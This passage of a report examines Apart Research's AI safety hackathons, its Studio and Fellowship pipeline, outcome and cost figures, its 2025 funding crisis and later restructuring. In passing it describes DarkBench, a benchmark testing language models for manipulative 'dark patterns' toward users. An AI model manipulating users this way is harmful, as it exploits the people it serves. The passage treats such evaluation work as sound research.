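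Organizers also had to plan for no-shows. In Mexico, 61 percent of registrants attended. In Bogotá, Gelves accepted about 60 applicants for roughly 40 places, expecting some to drop out. Only 33 arrived on Friday, and 24 were still working on Sunday, the day of a national election. The hub had already paid for meals for 40 people through the weekend.

Selection probably explains much of the difference in results. Gelves could choose about one applicant in three, asked each to describe a problem they wanted to work on and how they would start, and preferred people who already knew something about AI safety. The Mexican hubs were for beginners, and nobody there had published or done research in the field. If their 19 entries had been typical of the whole hackathon, about four would have reached the top 20 percent and nine or ten the top half. Only one reached the top 20 percent, and four reached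 the top half. AI Safety México reasonably considered this notable for a group with so little experience, though the entries were still below average.

Many beginners in Mexico also arrived expecting to build a product, as they would at an ordinary hackathon. The organizers noticed this during a three-hour practice session on the first day, early enough for mentors to steer the teams toward research questions.

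The problems in Bogotá were more practical. The internet connection was unreliable and the hub had no computing credits, so people used their own mobile data and paid for their own computing. The best technical mentors were available only online. Gelves had not published a list of participants, which made it harder to form teams and was reportedly part of the reason one strong participant left. The opening talks were also poorly received.

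Gelves, a political scientist who had never attended a hackathon, used AI agents to build the website, research speakers and draft invitations. Advertising on LinkedIn cost $177 and brought in one application. Messages to local technology groups and professors worked much better. Gelves still did most of the hands-on work at night and on weekends, around a full-time job, and concluded that organizers' time limited the hub more than money or a lack of talented applicants.

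## What happens to people and projects after the weekend?

For most participants, a sprint ends with a report and perhaps a judge's written feedback. Apart invites the strongest teams to continue. According to Apart Research's description in November 2025, these teams spent four to six weeks in the Studio after the 48-hour sprint, working out what to research next. The best Studio teams then joined the Apart Fellowship for four to six months and tried to publish a paper.

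### From a weekend to a paper

Teams began the Studio by turning their weekend report into a polished blog post or something else they could share. Apart Research's *Blogpost Studio Application* set the deadline at 13 to 15 days after the invitation. The post also served as an application for the rest of the Studio, which lasted about four weeks. In that time, participants wrote a formal research proposal, sometimes as part of a grant application. Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio* describes this second part as optional and says people could change teams for it. Participants worked mostly on their own, booked feedback sessions with staff on Discord and filled in a short progress form every week. Apart then invited the teams with the most suitable proposals to the Fellowship. It sometimes asked a reliable person to join another team even if it had turned down that person's own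 proposal.

Fellows worked remotely for at least ten hours a week, so they could keep their jobs. They got computing credits, travel support and help with grant applications, but normally no stipend. A research project manager supported each team, and senior researchers had only a small role. This let Apart take on teams in subjects where few experts had time to mentor, but it probably also meant that fellows got less expert criticism than in a program built around a senior mentor.

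Apart Research wrote in *A Global AI Safety Research Community*, its fellowship page from late 2025 or early 2026, that it usually invited the top 5 to 20 percent of sprint projects to the Studio. About 40 percent of Studio participants went on to the Fellowship. At these rates, 2 to 8 percent of entries would lead to a fellowship, or about 5 to 19 of the 234 entries in the September 2026 sprint.

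Apart Research told donors that it wanted "a wide entry and a narrow exit" and that letting people go after a sprint or the Studio was "a feature". A $12,500 sprint with 300 people costs Apart about $42 per participant. It estimated that supporting one person costs about $1,000 in the Studio and about $5,000 in the Fellowship. A weekend therefore lets Apart see cheaply what people can do before it spends much more on a few of them, and participants can find out whether they like the work without leaving their jobs.

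Who advanced depended on funding as well as quality. In the same appeal, Apart wrote that it was at capacity and couldn't support all its qualified applicants without more money. A weekend is also an imperfect test, because it favors people who can write up a small result quickly and because judges' scores are noisy.

### Did DarkBench begin at a sprint?

Some sprint projects have become papers. Alex Foote, a data scientist, took part in Apart's interpretability hackathon and was later lead author of a paper at ICLR 2023, a major machine learning conference. Apart Research reported that it helped develop the paper from Foote's weekend project.

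Apart's best-known paper, DarkBench, probably didn't start at a sprint. Apart called it a key result of its own research and did not link it to any sprint. DarkBench tests language models for "dark patterns", meaning tricks that manipulate users, much as a website might hide its cancel button. The paper earned an oral presentation at ICLR 2025, an honor that Apart said went to the top 1.8 percent of accepted papers. It also led the EU AI Office, which enforces part of Europe's AI law, to invite Kran to advise on testing for manipulation.

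Even so, a sprint may have provided one of the researchers. Apart Research wrote in 2025 about an entrepreneur who took part in the March 2024 hackathon with METR and joined METR's technical staff "largely because of our event". He also contributed to a project in Apart's lab and presented it at ICLR 2025, where it was selected for an oral presentation. He was almost certainly Sami Jawhar, who Apart later said had joined METR largely because of a hackathon project. The lab project may have been DarkBench, although Apart reported two ICLR orals at the time. Either way, Jawhar joined a lab project after the weekend, which is a different kind of success from turning a sprint entry into a paper.

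Akash Kundu did research with Apart before joining its staff, and was an evaluations engineer there by October 2026. Apart credited Kundu with first-author papers on DarkBench and at NeurIPS. Kundu had also contributed to a Singapore government report on testing AI systems and completed a fellowship in cooperative AI. Apart's short biography of Kundu does not mention a hackathon or the Apart Fellowship, so Kundu's career is weak evidence that the full route from hackathon to fellowship to job works.

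Eitán Sprejer also joined the staff and now leads the Fellowship. In a comment on Apart Research's 2025 appeal, Sprejer wrote that a weekend project gives aspiring researchers something to show when they apply for internships.

### What do the outcome figures count?

Apart has published these totals for its longer programs.

| When | Studio participants | Fellows | Papers | Placements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
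| About the start of 2024 | | 24 | 3 accepted, 5 under review | 2 expected |
| About May 2025 | 40 | 105 | 22 peer-reviewed | 26 |
| November 2025 | 45 | 105 | 22 peer-reviewed | 30 |
| October 2026 | | over 100 | over 60 | |

The first fellows joined in 2023, when the program was called the Apart Lab Fellowship and lasted three to six months. Ten of the 24 fellows had finished by about the start of 2024, and two expected to get research positions at Oxford. Apart added about 80 fellows over the next year and a half.

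The totals for November 2025 are doubtful. Apart Research labeled them as updated that month, but the numbers of fellows and papers had not changed since spring. In the same document, it reported that NeurIPS had accepted one Apart paper for its main conference and four for its workshops since June, so its count of 22 papers was probably too low. The Studio total had grown by only five people in about six months, after growing by 40 in the first six, so either the Studio had slowed sharply or Apart had not counted everyone.

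The more recent figure of over 60 isn't directly comparable because Apart Research called these "publications in AI safety" without specifying peer review, so some may be reports or preprints. It's also unclear how many papers came from sprints. The November 2025 figures of 22 papers and 485 sprint reports give one paper for every 22 reports, but the true rate would be lower if some papers began elsewhere, as DarkBench seems to have done.

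"Placement" is harder to interpret because Apart did not define it in either appeal. In a 2025 reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, Kran listed jobs at METR, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and at organizations less central to AI safety, such as AI for Animals. Four of the jobs were as research leads at Martian, a company that has also run a fellowship with Apart. Kran listed places on training programs separately, but it isn't clear whether Apart's total excluded them.

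The total also doesn't give a success rate for fellows. Thirty placements would be 29 percent of 105 fellows, but Jawhar's job at METR came from a hackathon, so some of the 30 may not have been fellows when they found their jobs. Thirty is about 0.6 percent of the more than 5,000 sprint participants. Neither percentage is very useful unless we know how many people wanted to change careers.

There is also no comparison group. Fellows had already done well at a sprint and were willing to spend months on research, usually without pay, so many of them might have found jobs in AI safety anyway. Luke Marks, who became a research fellow at Anthropic, estimated that the Apart Fellowship had provided 1.5 to 2 years of career progress that would not otherwise have happened. But Marks could only guess what would have happened without the fellowship, and Apart chose the example for its list of best case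 studies. Apart already has the teams' scores, so it could get better evidence by comparing teams that narrowly qualified for the Studio with teams that narrowly missed it.

Apart may also have missed some successes. It told donors that it had kept little data on people at local sites, and that organizers in Paris, at Georgia Tech and elsewhere had reported several career changes. It was trying to improve its tracking. Some people left well-paid careers for this work, which at least suggests that they took it seriously. Philip Quirke, for example, had worked in IT without any AI experience and went on to lead research at Martian and manage research at FAR.AI, an AI safety nonprofit.

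### Are the costs plausible?

Apart's estimate of $12,500 per sprint is fairly close to other figures. Its earlier proposal, *Research and Talent Acceleration*, put the cost at $2,000 to $12,000, often with help from partners. In spring 2025, Apart asked for $50,000 to run three sprints, or about $16,700 each. Open Philanthropy had granted it $161,280 for monthly hackathons in January 2025, according to Longterm Wiki. If that grant covered a year, it came to $13,440 per event.

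The $5,000 per fellow is also consistent with Apart's estimate that $100,000 would pay for four peer-reviewed papers, or $25,000 each. With 105 fellows and 22 papers, there were 4.8 fellows per paper, so each paper cost about $24,000. Apart described the November estimates as averages from its most recent groups, and expected extra places to cost less because it already had the staff and software.

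A job placement costs much more than a fellowship. Apart raised about $680,000 in the year before its spring 2025 appeal. Dividing that one year's funding by all 30 placements since Apart began gives almost $23,000 each, and the full cost must be higher because Apart also spent money in other years. But the money also paid for papers and for weekend hackathons with thousands of participants, so it would be unfair to attribute all of it to the placements.

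### The 2025 funding crisis

In spring 2025, Apart Research had only enough money to last until June. It asked for $954,800 to pay for another year, including $691,200 for the equivalent of eight full-time staff. It could continue for three months with $238,700, but with only $120,000 it would have to cut staff and all its programs. Early in the campaign, people had offered $346 on Manifund.

A former participant who had donated about $300 posted *Why is Apart Research suddenly in dire need of funding* (2025) on the Effective Altruism Forum. The participant asked whether a major funder had withdrawn, why Apart had no reserves, and whether it had hired too quickly.

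Kran replied that Apart had been confident of another grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, a charitable fund that supports work on AI risk, because it had exceeded the goals of the previous one. According to Kran, Apart's application was the second-highest rated by its reviewer, but the fund was short of money and rejected it because of the size of the request. Apart had also received less than it hoped from Open Philanthropy, and slow replies from funders had left it little time to find money elsewhere.

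Apart had planned its growth by assuming that its funding would keep rising as it had from 2022 to 2024. Kran conceded that it might have been better to stay at its mid-2024 size for longer. He thought Apart should have followed its funders' finances more closely and met the funders in person more often in San Francisco and London. He wrote that donors could still find money for specific research projects, but few would pay for an organization's general work to bring people into the field.

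Some commenters suspected Open Philanthropy had withdrawn its support. Kran denied this and said its smaller grants had been "pivotal", although he found its lack of support for Apart's growth "somewhat hard to decipher". The January grant for hackathons supports his denial. One commenter guessed that Open Philanthropy preferred to help people later in their careers. The funders did not give their reasons in the discussion, so it is impossible to tell how much they doubted Apart's results.

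Kran argued that a rejection does not mean an idea is bad, noting that many early investors had turned down Airbnb and Amazon. That is true but doesn't help much, because investors also turn down many companies that go on to fail. The Manifund reviewer who had earlier suspected Apart of exaggerating had also wondered why nobody else had funded it. Apart answered then that its small team had not had time to raise money seriously.

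Kran also thought people misunderstood what Apart did. He wrote that it was more than a hackathon organizer, since its staff spent most of their working hours on the lab and on helping new researchers publish. Between 9 and 15 Apart researchers had attended each of the three latest major AI conferences. Most sprint participants were graduate students or further along, not undergraduates, and he estimated that 30 to 40 percent were mid-career technical professionals, though he hadn't checked the numbers.

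Later figures partly support him. Apart Research reported that 74 percent of the people in its longer programs were working professionals and 26 percent were students, with a median of 4.3 years of professional experience. But these people had already passed at least one round of selection, so the figures do not describe everyone at a sprint. Several supporters of the appeal valued Apart's work with beginners, which Kran was playing down. Felix Michalak praised Apart because hardly anyone else offered beginners such as undergraduates a way into the field.

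### After the appeal

Apart survived, but it's unclear how much it raised. In a reply to a donor on Manifund, it announced that Kran had become chairman of the board. He was also interim CEO while he and others looked for a replacement, and he was building Seldon, a for-profit "sister organization" working on security for advanced AI. By November 2025, Apart had about four full-time staff, half the number in its spring budget. This suggests that its fundraising fell well short of $954,800, although some people may have left for other reasons.

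Jaime Raldúa Veuthey, a research engineer at Apart during the appeal, had become CEO by 2026. Kran stayed on the board. Hoelscher-Obermaier, previously research director, was a research advisor by October 2026.

Apart Research had also shifted considerably toward research by its own employees. In 2025 it had mostly helped outside researchers develop their ideas, but it now had a research division that tested advanced AI models for harmful manipulation, the subject of DarkBench. Of the eight people Apart listed that month, two were research scientists, two were evaluations engineers, one coordinated the sprints and another led the Fellowship.

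The Studio seems to have ended as a separate program in 2026. Apart introduced it in late 2024 to make the route more efficient, and still described it on the fellowship page from late 2025 or early 2026. By October 2026, Apart named only Sprints and Fellowships as its programs. For the December sprint, it plans to send selected teams to the Fellowship and offers winners a "fellowship fast-track", without mentioning the Studio. Apart may have moved some of the Studio's work into the Fellowship, but it does not seem to have explained the change.

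Apart now has several kinds of fellowship, and a sprint isn't the only way in. Partners can set the research questions for fellowships lasting about 16 weeks. According to *Applications open for the Secure Program Synthesis* (2026), one of these, on automatically generating secure software, took applications directly, required at least eight hours a week and was normally unpaid. Foresight Institute's *Jaime Raldua Veuthey* (2026) describes an Apart Fellowship in which researchers work together in person, full-time, for six to eight weeks. By December 2026 Apart had added a third program to its website, called Grand Challenges, for research on "hard open problems in AI safety".
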